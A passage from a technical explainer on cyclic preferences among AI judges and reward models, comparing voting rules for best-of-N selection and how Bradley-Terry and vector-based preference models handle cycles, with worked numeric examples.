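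A judge can fail the second condition without being wrong. A judge who counted attributes in every comparison would always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, giving a sum of 3, but the cycle would still come from a real trade-off. Choices that satisfy the condition can still leave a developer without a best response, as the adviser's do.

### Checking a suspected cycle

The first check on a pairwise judge is to swap the order of the responses. If the verdict follows the position instead of the text, it is not evidence of a trade-off. Position bias alone may explain many cycles, as Xu and colleagues' results for GPT-4-Turbo suggest.

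Next, the developer can repeat each comparison with some randomness in the judge's output or small changes to the instructions. Without either, the judge would mostly return the same verdict, even if that verdict were unreliable. Attribute reward models give fixed scores, so the equivalent check is to score the responses with several models trained from different random starting points. If the honesty ranking of A, B and C changes between models, the cycle may depend on scoring errors.

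The margins then need comparing with their sampling error. With n independent verdicts on a pair, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about 0.5/√n. The number of verdicts needed to put a win rate two standard errors above one half is therefore about 1/margin². For a judge whose win rates match either the vote shares or the averaged probabilities for A, B and C, this gives:

| Link | Verdicts needed at the vote share (0.667) | Verdicts needed at the averaged probability |
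|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 36 | 320 (at 0.556) |
| B beats C | 36 | 1,360 (at 0.527) |
| C beats A | 36 | 6,220 (at 0.513) |

A weak cycle can therefore be real but require too many verdicts to confirm. All three links need to pass, because reversing any one removes the cycle. A developer who searches many groups of responses should also use half of the verdicts to find cycles and the other half to check them. If the judge picks at random on all three pairs, a cycle found in the first half has a one in eight chance of reappearing in the same direction in the second.

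For a cycle that survives, the developer can check whether the attribute votes explain each preference in it. A judge whose verdicts on A, B and C match the majority vote may be choosing the response that is better on most attributes. If the judge prefers C to A when every attribute favours A, the cause is more likely to be a bias or an attribute missing from the list. Comparing verdicts on the whole checklist with verdicts on single items can help locate the inconsistency.

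The developer should choose the rule before looking at the verdicts, because some rule will fit almost any cycle. The reverse cycle among A, B and C, for example, fits the rule of picking the response that scores higher on the attribute with the largest gap. Even a rule chosen in advance will match all three verdicts of a judge that picks at random one time in eight, so the developer should test it on many prompts. A match doesn't prove that the attribute scores are right. A different judge, or a person checking the facts, may reveal an error that the first judge always makes.

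### Splitting the graph into ranking and cyclic parts

HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues published in 2011, measures how much of a preference graph a single ranking can explain. It gives each response a score s and chooses the scores so that the differences between them come as close as possible to the observed margins. Formally, it minimises the sum over all pairs of

(margin of A over B − (s_A − s_B))²

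The differences between the fitted scores are the ranking part of the margins, and the remainder is the cyclic part. If the developer has compared every pair equally often, each response's score is the sum of its margins, counting losses as negative, divided by the number of responses.

For the averaged probabilities, A's margins are 0.056 over B and −0.013 over C, so its score is 0.043/3 = 0.014. B scores −0.010 and C scores −0.005. With three responses, the cyclic part is the same on every link and equals the average margin around the cycle:

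| Link | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| B over C | 0.027 | −0.005 | 0.032 |
| C over A | 0.013 | −0.019 | 0.032 |

The scores rank A first, C second and B third, although B beats C. But the ranking part accounts for only 24% of the total squared margin, and the cyclic part for the other 76%. For the majority vote, the margins are all 1/6, so every score is zero and the whole graph is cyclic. For the score sums, the leads are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which add up to zero, so there is no cyclic part.

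Noise also contributes to the cyclic part, so a large cyclic part does not necessarily indicate a trade-off. If the margins were independent noise of equal variance, the cyclic part would on average make up (n − 2)/n of the total squared margin for n responses, which is a third for three responses and half for four. Noise averages out as the developer collects more verdicts, while a stable cycle remains.

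The cyclic part is also easier to measure than the weakest link because it pools all the comparisons. In the example, it would be two standard errors above zero with about 330 verdicts per pair, while the link from C to A would need 6,220. However, a non-zero cyclic part does not guarantee a cycle. Bradley-Terry scores of 3, 2 and 1 give win probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and the margins have a cyclic part of 0.027 although the scores put the options in a clear order. Splitting the log-odds instead of the margins avoids this problem, since log-odds under the Bradley-Terry model are exact differences in score. For A, B and C, the log-odds give the same cyclic share as the margins, 76%, because the probabilities are all close to one half.

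### What is lost when a trade-off is deleted

Topological Consensus Rewards cannot identify an error in the majority vote on A, B and C, because each response has one win and one loss. The result depends on which response the algorithm happens to place first:

| Treatment | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three links | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place A first and delete C's win over A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
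| Place B first and delete A's win over B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Place C first and delete B's win over C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Deleting C's win over A removes the only comparison in which a response won on honesty and brevity despite being less helpful. Training then pushes the policy towards A, the most helpful response, and away from C, the briefest, although the developer never decided that helpfulness mattered more.

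Rescaling also hides how weak the evidence was. If A had beaten both B and C, and B had beaten C, the rewards would have been 2, 0 and −2. After rescaling to the same standard deviation, these are identical to 1, 0 and −1, so an arbitrary order affects training as strongly as a clear one. The effects of arbitrary orders cancel out on average and only add noise if the starting response is random, but they could add up to a bias if the algorithm breaks ties in a way that favours some kinds of response.

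When three responses form a cycle, each has one win, so the ELSPR filter would treat them as tied. None of the six original verdicts (three pairs in two orders) matches a tie, so the filter would delete them all. The judge would then train mostly on cases where the attributes agree, and would have little guidance on the conflicts it will still have to decide.

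## Choosing one response when the comparisons form a cycle

A developer who knows that a cycle is real may still have to return one response. This happens in best-of-N selection, where a developer samples N responses to a prompt and shows the user only the best. Voting theorists have proposed many rules for this situation. Several pick A in the running example, but they differ in how much computation they need and in how easily a duplicate response can change the result.

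### What a cycle takes away

Under both a majority vote and averaged Bradley-Terry probabilities, response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so whichever response the developer returns, another one beats it.

A knock-out contest does produce a winner, but the order of play decides which:

| First match | Winner | Second match | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
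| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The response left out of the first comparison always wins. A program that keeps the winner of each comparison and compares it with the next response on the list would therefore return whichever of the three came last.

A response that doesn't win can also change which response does. If the policy writes only A and C, C wins. If it also writes B, and the developer's rule picks A from the resulting cycle, B has changed the winner from C to A. Every rule that picks one response from a cycle of three and follows the pairwise result when there are only two has this problem, because removing the response that the winner beats leaves only the winner and the response that beats it.

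### Rules that use the comparisons

Under a majority vote, each response in the cycle beats the next with two thirds of the votes, so no rule that treats the responses alike can choose between them using only the votes. The averaged probabilities contain more information because they differ across the comparisons. A beats B with probability 0.556, B beats C with probability 0.527, and C beats A with probability 0.513.

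Copeland's rule picks the response with the most pairwise wins, or the most wins minus losses. A, B and C have one win and one loss each, so they tie.

**Highest average win rate.** The Borda rule averages each response's win probability over all its opponents. A scores 0.522, C 0.493 and B 0.486, so A wins. Unlike Copeland's rule, the Borda rule can reject a Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. If blue and red are the only options, blue wins. If green is added, it loses to both, but red now wins under the Borda rule because its average vote share is 70% and blue's is only 60%.

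**Smallest worst defeat.** The minimax rule picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. A loses to C by a margin of 0.013, C to B by 0.027 and B to A by 0.056, so A wins again. With four or more responses, minimax can pick one that loses every comparison. Suppose three responses beat each other in a cycle with probability 0.67, and each beats a fourth with probability 0.51. Minimax picks the fourth because its worst defeat is smaller than those of the other three.

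**Dropping the weakest link.** Ranked pairs takes the wins from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts A over B, then B over C, and rejects C over A, which gives the order A, B, C. The Kemeny rule considers every possible order and picks the one that agrees most with the comparisons. For three responses in a cycle, this also drops the weakest link and gives the same order. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) note in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* that the Kemeny rule puts any Condorcet winner first, but requires too much computation when there are many options. Eight responses have only 40,320 possible orders, so the rule is practical for a small sample.

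The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If a Condorcet winner exists, the set contains only that response. Otherwise it contains more than one, and in the example it contains all three. The rule can then eliminate some responses but does not choose among the rest, so it is useful if a person or a second rule can make that choice.

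**Falling back on the score sum.** A developer with attribute scores can add them up when the comparisons produce no winner. A has 6.5 points and the others have 6 each, so A wins. This requires a common scale for the attributes, which voting was meant to avoid, but the scale affects only prompts with a cycle. Restricting the fallback to the Smith set ensures it never overrides a Condorcet winner.

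Five of these rules pick A, but their agreement is weaker support for A than it seems. Minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny all pick A because C's win over A is the weakest of the three wins. That win is weak because averaging gives some credit for A's large lead in helpfulness, which also raises A's score sum.

### The von Neumann winner

Another approach is to choose a response at random, with probabilities set so that the average margin against every response is zero or positive. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) call such a mix a von Neumann winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*.

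A mix of this kind always exists. Suppose two players each pick a response, and the payoff is the margin between the two responses. The game is the same for both players, so neither can guarantee an average payoff above zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each can guarantee at least zero by choosing at random with the right probabilities. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the weight.

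For a cycle of three, the weights follow from a short calculation. Write x for A's margin over B, y for B's margin over C, and z for C's margin over A, and let a, b and c be the weights on the three responses. The mix has these average margins:

- against A: cz − bx
- against B: ax − cy
- against C: by − az

None of them may be negative. Multiplying the first by y, the second by z and the third by x, then adding the results, gives exactly zero. Non-negative numbers that add up to zero must all be zero, so cz = bx, ax = cy and by = az. The weights are therefore in the ratio

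a : b : c = y : z : x

Each response gets weight in proportion to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.056 between A and B, 0.027 between B and C, and 0.013 between A and C, so A gets 28.3% of the weight, B gets 13.2% and C gets 58.5%.

C gets the most weight in the mix, although it has a lower score sum and a lower average win rate than A. C is the only response that beats A, but it gains only 0.013 against A, while B loses 0.056. The mix therefore needs 4.4 times as much C as B to break even against A.

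Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants from the choice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that for a symmetric cycle, where all the margins are equal, a uniform mix properly reflects the lack of agreement, whereas a method that settles on one option does so by accident. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes two voting theorists, Felsenthal and Machover, who consider the lottery entirely fair but think only evidence could show whether people would accept it.

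The case for the mix is weak here for a developer who has to show one user one response. Always returning A gives a win probability of at least 0.487 against any alternative. The mix raises this minimum only to 0.5, and it lowers the average score sum from 6.5 to 6.14. The 0.5 minimum also applies only before the response is drawn, so the user may still get C, which loses to B. The mix helps more when the cycle is strong, or when an opponent can keep responding to the developer's choice, as in some methods for training a policy.

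The weights can also change abruptly when a win probability crosses 0.5. If C beat A with probability 0.499 instead of 0.513, A would be the Condorcet winner and get all the weight. If the probability were 0.501, A would get 32%, B 1% and C 67%. It would take about a million verdicts from a judge to tell these two cases apart reliably. Average win rate, minimax and ranked pairs all pick A in both cases.

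*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) reduces this instability by adding to the game a penalty for concentrating the weight. The penalised game has exactly one solution, and small errors in the margins change it only slightly. However, a response can keep some weight even when a Condorcet winner beats it. The paper treats every option with positive weight as a winner, which for A, B and C gives the same result as the Smith set.

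Without a penalty, more than one mix can qualify, but this is rare. According to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), exactly one mix qualifies when an odd number of voters rank the options without ties, so a majority vote among three attributes with no ties gives a single mix.

### Do the rules disagree in practice?

These selection methods can disagree completely. Dudík and colleagues construct a case with five options in which the fourth beats three of the others and has the highest average win rate, but gets no weight in the von Neumann winner. The first three options form a cycle and share the weight equally. The fourth loses heavily to the first and only narrowly beats the second and third, so an equal mix of the first three beats it on average.

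In data from search engines, such cases were very rare. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million sets of ranking methods, with simulated users choosing between the results. In more than 99.9% of the sets, the von Neumann winner gave weight to at least one option with the most wins. It usually gave weight to one or three options, and never to more than five. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports a similar overlap of 99.94% with the options that had the most wins, but only 77.66% with those that had the highest average win rate. Choosing between counting wins and averaging win rates may therefore matter more often than choosing between counting wins and using a lottery. Both results are for ranking methods, so they don't measure how often the rules would disagree on responses to a prompt.

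### The number of comparisons

The number of comparisons is a real constraint only with pairwise judges, which need at least two calls for each pair.

A knock-out contest between eight responses takes seven matches, while comparing every pair takes 28. If there is a Condorcet winner, the developer doesn't need all 28. Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, cites a result from 1997 that

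2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2

comparisons are always enough to find the Condorcet winner among n responses, or to establish that there is none. For eight responses this is 11. The developer first runs a knock-out, whose winner will have faced three of the seven others, and then compares that winner with the remaining four. If it loses any of these matches, there is no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner would have won the knock-out.

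Finding the response with the most wins can require comparing every pair. Dey proves this with a set of responses in which each wins exactly half of its comparisons, so reversing any single result would change the answer. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed to find the Smith set or the von Neumann winner also grows with the square of the number of responses, though fewer are needed when the Smith set is small.

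### Duplicate responses

A policy often writes nearly the same response more than once, which can affect the result under some rules. Suppose the sample contains two copies of A, which tie with each other. C beats both copies and loses to B, so it has two wins and one loss. Each copy of A has one win and one loss, and B has one win and two losses. Copeland's rule picks C because A, which C beats, appears twice.

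The other rules respond differently:

- **Average win rate:** with three copies of C, B overtakes A, because B's win over C counts three times.
- **Kemeny:** with three copies of A, C comes first. Keeping A ahead would now contradict C's win three times, and the total of those three margins is larger than B's margin over C.
- **Minimax and ranked pairs:** exact copies change nothing, because they do not change the size of any defeat.
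- **Von Neumann winner:** copies share the weight of the original, so the other responses keep theirs. Dudík and colleagues consider this a major advantage over counting wins.

Adding a response that is not a copy of an existing one can still change the von Neumann winner. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example where a beaten option's weight rises from zero to a third when a new option completes a cycle. In the running example, B gets no weight when A is the only alternative, but 13.2% once C is available.

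Near-copies cause more trouble under a majority vote than under averaged probabilities. If a second version of A is 0.1 points worse on every attribute, it loses to A by three votes to none, the same margin as for a far worse response. Its averaged win probability against A is 0.475, which reflects that the two are almost equal. A developer who counts votes should therefore merge near-copies before choosing.

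| Rule | Choice between A, B and C | Comparisons for 8 responses | Can exact copies change the choice? | Always picks a Condorcet winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | depends on the order | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Most wins (Copeland) | three-way tie | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Average win rate (Borda) | A | 28 | Yes | No |
| Smallest worst defeat (minimax) | A | 28 | No | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | A | 28 | No | Yes |
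| Kemeny | A | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Smith set | all three | up to 28 | No | Yes |
| Score sum | A | none, only scores | No | No |
| Von Neumann winner | A 28%, B 13%, C 59% | up to 28 | No | Yes |

### Best-of-N selection in current systems

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry in a machine translation competition. Two language models each wrote eight translations of a text. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge, compared every pair from the same model in both orders, and the translation with the most wins minus losses advanced. The paper traces the method to Ramon Llull, who described it in the thirteenth century.

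To choose between the two finalists, the researchers compared each with all the translations from the other model. The two stages together took 142 judge calls, while comparing all 16 translations with each other would have taken 240. The shortcut still finds any translation that wins every comparison in both orders, because it would get the highest possible score at both stages.

In tests on older English-to-Chinese translations, the method picked the translation that human annotators rated highest out of eight in 20.2% of cases. The specialised scoring model that agreed most with the annotators overall picked it in 14.1% of cases, and random choice would pick it in 12.5%. This is good evidence for the system as a whole but weaker evidence for pairwise comparison, because the judge was also a much newer and more general model than the scorers.

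Two features of the system could matter if cycles occur. Each model wrote its translations one after another, with instructions to improve on the previous one, so the samples probably contained near-copies. The system also counts wins, which leaves a symmetric cycle tied, so it needs a separate rule to break the tie.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) is closer to the case of several attributes. Guan and Du sampled eight answers to each problem and ran a knock-out contest between them. Five judges voted on each match, each assessing a different aspect or using a different way of checking, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. On mathematics, general knowledge and chess problems, this was more accurate than having one general judge vote five times. For GPT-5.2 on competition mathematics, the five different judges scored 39.8% and the general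 judge scored 31.2%.

Knock-outs depend on the order of play, so Guan and Du repeated theirs with five random draws. For GPT-5.2, accuracy on a task about legal chess moves ranged from 68.7% to 71.3%. They attribute the small range to most problems having several correct answers in the sample, so that losing one to an unlucky draw did little harm. Different answers may still have won in different draws, and this may matter to the user on an open-ended question, where the answers differ in kind.

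Comparing every pair on the chess task and counting wins raised accuracy from 70% to 75.7%. The maximum possible was 80%, because the other problems had no correct answer in the sample. Guan and Du conclude that a knock-out captures most of the available information, but the extra comparisons closed more than half of the remaining gap to 80%. Each judge's preferences were consistent in 89% to 98% of groups of three. Those percentages describe individual judges, and the combined vote could contain additional cycles.

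More comparisons did not always help. *BracketRank* (2026) describes a system that ranks documents by having groups of them compete. A full contest between all groups scored worse than a knock-out, which the paper attributes to noise from excessive comparisons. But additional verdicts normally average out noise, so the way the system converted results into a ranking may better explain the lower score.

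Another option is to seed the tournament instead of pairing responses at random. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, found that random pairing often made strong responses meet early and eliminate each other. They first compare every response with one that the policy writes without random sampling, and use the results to keep the strongest apart. This takes about 2N comparisons for N responses, and they report that it ranks responses nearly as accurately as comparing every pair. But seeding cannot resolve a real cycle. If three responses form a cycle and the top seed sits out the first match, it wins because of its seeding.

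### A procedure for choosing a rule

Since most prompts probably have a Condorcet winner in a small sample, a developer can look for one first and keep the more expensive steps for the rest:

1. **Merge near-copies.** This prevents the number of times the policy repeats itself from affecting the result.
2. **Look for a Condorcet winner.** With a pairwise judge, run a knock-out and compare its winner with the responses it has not faced. Return that response if it wins every match.
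3. **If there is none, compare the remaining pairs and find the Smith set.** Discard everything outside it.
4. **Check the weakest link.** If its margin is within the judge's error, treat it as a tie. In the example, treating C's win over A as a tie leaves A as the only unbeaten response.
5. **If the cycle remains, choose within the Smith set.** Use the score sum if the attributes have a credible common scale, and ranked pairs if they do not but the margins are meaningful. If all the margins are equal and there is no such scale, choose at random.

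The last step is adequate when cycles are rare and the responses in them are about equally good. A developer should re-examine the attributes if the same conflict recurs across many prompts or if a poor choice could do harm. In those cases, a general rule for breaking cycles would determine how much honesty or helpfulness matters without anyone having considered it.

One way to set priorities is to give one attribute more votes. Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness to their five judges and gave it up to three votes. The selected mathematics solutions became 8% to 16% shorter, with at most three fewer correct answers in any setting. Extra votes give less control when there are only three attributes. Two attributes support each link in the cycle between A, B and C, so the cycle survives until one attribute has at least as many votes as the other two together. If it has more votes than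 the other two together, it decides every comparison alone.

Minimum standards can be more precise. The developer discards any response that scores below a fixed level on an attribute, then compares the rest. A minimum of 1.5 on a single attribute resolves the example in three different ways:

| Minimum standard | Response removed | Remaining comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of at least 1.5 | C | A beats B | A |
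| Honesty of at least 1.5 | A | B beats C | B |
| Brevity of at least 1.5 | B | C beats A | C |

A minimum standard applies to each response separately, so it cannot create a cycle, unlike a threshold on the difference between two responses. Three or more responses that pass may still form a cycle. If the developer required a score of at least 1.5 on all three attributes, A, B and C would all fail, and sampling new responses would make more sense than choosing among these three.

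## What a reward model learns from cyclic comparisons

A reward model gives each response one number, so it cannot represent a cycle. It still scores every response when trained on cyclic comparisons. Which response scores highest depends on the strength of each preference, how often each pair appears in the data, and whether the labels record vote shares or only winners. Some newer models store several numbers per response and can represent the cycle.

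### When scores can match the comparisons

Liu and colleagues, who proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, also proved that when no two responses tie, a reward function can capture a set of preferences if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. By "capture" they mean that the function gives the winner of every comparison the higher score.

If the preferences among responses A, B and C form a cycle, no scalar reward r can match all of them, because the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Such a reward always exists for a finite set of responses with no ties and no cycles. One response in the set, the Condorcet winner, is preferred to every other, so it gets the highest score. The remaining responses still have no cycle, so the winner among them gets the next-highest score, and so on until every response has a score.

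This definition only requires the right order. Bradley-Terry scores also fix the probabilities, so even without a cycle the fit may be only approximate.

### Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to a cycle

Suppose the training data contain one label for each pair of responses: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C predict two of the three labels correctly, with losses of 0.31, 0.31 and 2.13, or 2.75 in total. Equal scores have a loss of 0.69 on each comparison, or 2.08 in total. The wrong prediction adds more loss than the two right ones remove, so the fit gives all three responses the same score. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this case as an example.

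If the margins differ, the scores differ too. When the loss is at its minimum, the following holds for each response i:

sum over j of P(i beats j) = sum over j of σ(r_i − r_j)

The left side is the response's total win rate in the data, and the right side is the total that the scores predict. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, because it is more likely to beat each shared opponent and has a better-than-even chance against the lower-scoring response. So if every pair appears equally often in the data, the fit ranks responses by total win rate, as the Borda rule does. Xiao and colleagues credit this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024).

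For the averaged probabilities in the running example, the fitted scores are 0.058 for A, −0.019 for C and −0.038 for B, so the order is A, C, B.

| Comparison | Win rate in the data | Win rate the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.556 | 0.524 |
| B over C | 0.527 | 0.495 |
| C over A | 0.513 | 0.481 |

This order agrees with only one of the three comparisons, although the order A, B, C would agree with two. Every prediction is too low by 0.032, which is the cyclic part of the same margins in the HodgeRank decomposition, so the fit has in effect removed that part and kept the rest.

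The result changes if some pairs appear more often than others. In the majority vote, each response beats the next with two thirds of the votes, so equal numbers of comparisons give all three the same score. If the data contain ten times as many comparisons between A and B as between either other pair, the scores become 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. The preferences are still symmetric, so A ranks first only because of which pairs the developer chose to label.

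### Does the fit respect a Condorcet winner?

Like the Borda rule, a Bradley-Terry fit can put a Condorcet winner second. In the earlier colour example, where three people rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue, the fitted scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The fit therefore predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer blue to red.

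Researchers disagree about how much failures like this matter in practice. On one side, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against criteria from voting theory. One criterion, pairwise majority consistency, requires the scores to match the order of the majority preferences whenever those preferences form a consistent order. An earlier counterexample relied on comparing some pairs more often than others. According to Xiao and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that the standard fit can fail even when all pairs are compared equally often, if the reward function is linear in its parameters. In this setting, changing one parameter can change the scores of many responses at once. The fit can then even rank a response below one that every labeler likes less.

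Xiao and colleagues respond that the fit does better on the kind of data developers actually collect. They prove two results for a fit that can give each response any score.

In the first case, every pair has exactly one label. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may contain cycles. Each win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's total win rate is its number of wins. A Condorcet winner has the most wins and gets the highest score. A response that never loses has no finite optimal score, so its score keeps rising until training stops, but the order is still correct.

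In the second case, several labelers each rank all the responses, and the developer replaces their votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The fitted reward model again ranks responses by number of wins, which is Copeland's rule. In the colour example, blue has two wins, red has one and green has none, so blue comes first.

| Result | Reward function | Labels | What the fit does |
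|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, standard fit | Linear in its parameters | Equally many for each pair | Can miss a consistent majority order or a unanimous preference |
| Ge and colleagues, majority labels | Linear in its parameters | One majority label per pair | Keeps a consistent majority order, but can fail the other standards |
| Xiao and colleagues, single labels | Any score for each response | One person's label per pair | Puts a Condorcet winner among the labels first |
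| Xiao and colleagues, majority labels | Any score for each response | One majority label per pair, from complete rankings | Puts the labelers' Condorcet winner first and keeps unanimous preferences |

These results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions. The result for majority labels is useful to a developer who has several labels per pair. The result for single labels is weaker than it appears, because it concerns the winner among the labels, which may not be the response that most people prefer. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each pair of colours. Red then wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%. The fit puts red first more often than blue, although blue is the Condorcet winner among the five people.

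Xiao and colleagues cite InstructGPT as a practical example of single labels. But its labels came from rankings, so the reward model only had to recover one person's order.

A neural reward model also shares its parameters across prompts, so a label that favours a brief answer on one prompt affects the scores of brief answers on others. Thousands of single labels on similar pairs may therefore act like repeated labels on one pair, which would bring back the ranking by average win rate. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of the standard fit largely incidental, because it results from developers paying for only one label per comparison.

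### When there is no Condorcet winner

Neither theorem determines which response comes first if no Condorcet winner exists. With majority labels, however, every response in the Smith set still scores higher than every response outside it, because it beats all of them and so has more wins. If A, B and C form a cycle at the top, the fit gives them equal scores, above all the rest. The reward model can therefore still train a policy to avoid the weaker responses, but it gives no reason to prefer any one of the three over the other two.

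If a judge labels each pair of A, B and C once, using the averaged probabilities, the labels can hide the lack of a winner. They contain a Condorcet winner 75% of the time (A in 27% of cases, C in 24% and B in 23%) and show a cycle in the other 25%. A developer who looks at the labels for one prompt will therefore usually see a consistent order that is partly due to chance.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that developers should care about both which response ranks first and how often a policy writes each one. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, they suggest the policy could write it 60% of the time. For more than two responses, they look for a mix in which the probabilities of any two responses are in the same ratio as the votes between them. They prove that such a mix exists exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. A majority vote on A, B and C would require A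 to be twice as likely as B, B twice as likely as C, and C twice as likely as A, which is impossible.

### Representing a cycle with vectors

Zhang and colleagues propose a way around these limits in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Their General Preference Model gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, and calculates a preference from two vectors. In two dimensions, if A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the score for A over B is

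s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and the probability that A beats B is σ(s(A, B)). Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the score but not its size, a property called skew-symmetry. The order in which a developer enters the responses therefore cannot affect the verdict, unlike with a pairwise judge.

The score equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A therefore beats every response that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle:

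- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The scores are:

- A over B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each response beats the next with probability σ(0.866), or 0.70. If the second number in every vector is 1 instead, the score for A over B becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

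Vectors of different lengths can represent unequal margins. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 0.225) for B and (−0.483, −0.051) for C reproduce the averaged probabilities of 0.556, 0.527 and 0.513. Zhang and colleagues make every vector the same length to keep training stable and let the prompt set the overall strength of the preferences. With only two dimensions, equal lengths rule out some cycles, including this one, because the log-odds of A over B exceed the other two combined. A second pair of dimensions removes the restriction.

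With more dimensions, the model calculates a score for each pair of dimensions and takes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k dimensions are enough to represent any set of preferences among k responses. The network still processes each response only once, as an ordinary reward model does.

A developer with separate attribute reward models may not need a General Preference Model. Each of the responses A, B and C already has a vector of three attribute scores, and averaging the Bradley-Terry probabilities across attributes gives the cyclic preferences. It is more useful to a developer who has only overall comparisons.

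### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the General Preference Model. Suppose responses A, B and C form a cycle, and a fourth response, D, beats all three. In two dimensions, the vectors of the responses D beats must all lie within one half-turn. But the vectors of a cycle are spread around the circle, so no half-turn contains all three, and the model cannot represent both the cycle and D's wins.

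Four dimensions are enough for this example, with one pair for D and the other for the cycle. Huang and colleagues claim that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model cannot also represent a response that beats every member. Their proof uses a cycle with the same vectors in every pair of dimensions. But a model with at least four dimensions could represent that cycle in one pair and use another for the dominant response, so their example does not prove the claim.

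Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary reward score to the vector score:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

The cyclic part is a General Preference Model with fixed-length vectors, which limits how much it can affect the preference score. D can therefore beat A, B and C if its reward is high enough, while those three still form a cycle.

For the averaged probabilities, rewards of 0.058 for A, −0.019 for C and −0.039 for B, together with three evenly spaced vectors, reproduce the preferences exactly:

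| Comparison | Difference in reward | Cyclic part | Total log-odds | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.097 | 0.128 | 0.225 | 0.556 |
| B over C | −0.019 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.527 |
| C over A | −0.077 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.513 |

The rewards are almost the same as the Bradley-Terry scores, but the model also keeps the cyclic part that the Bradley-Terry fit discards.

A trained model may not fully separate the ranking from the cyclic part. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the vectors may have captured some of the ranking. The reward alone may therefore not fully measure overall quality.

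### Tests on constructed cycles

To test whether their General Preference Model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, each with 216 to 363 examples. They looked for sets of three responses whose attribute scores could form a cycle, then labelled the preference in each pair using an attribute on which the winner scored higher. They trained it and a Bradley-Terry model on each dataset, basing both on the small language model Gemma 2B.

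| Attributes in the cycle | Bradley-Terry accuracy | General Preference Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

The Bradley-Terry model uses a single score, so it can get at most two thirds of the comparisons in a cycle of three right. It came within about five percentage points of that limit on three of the four datasets.

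The perfect scores are good evidence that the General Preference Model can store a cycle, but not that it can predict cycles among responses it wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained the models for 50 passes through the data, then tested them on different pairs from the same dataset.

The labels do not represent a normal way of combining attributes, because the deciding attribute changes from one pair to the next. The researcher could produce a cycle in either direction among A, B and C by choosing which attribute decides each pair. The datasets therefore cannot show how common cycles are under a fixed rule.

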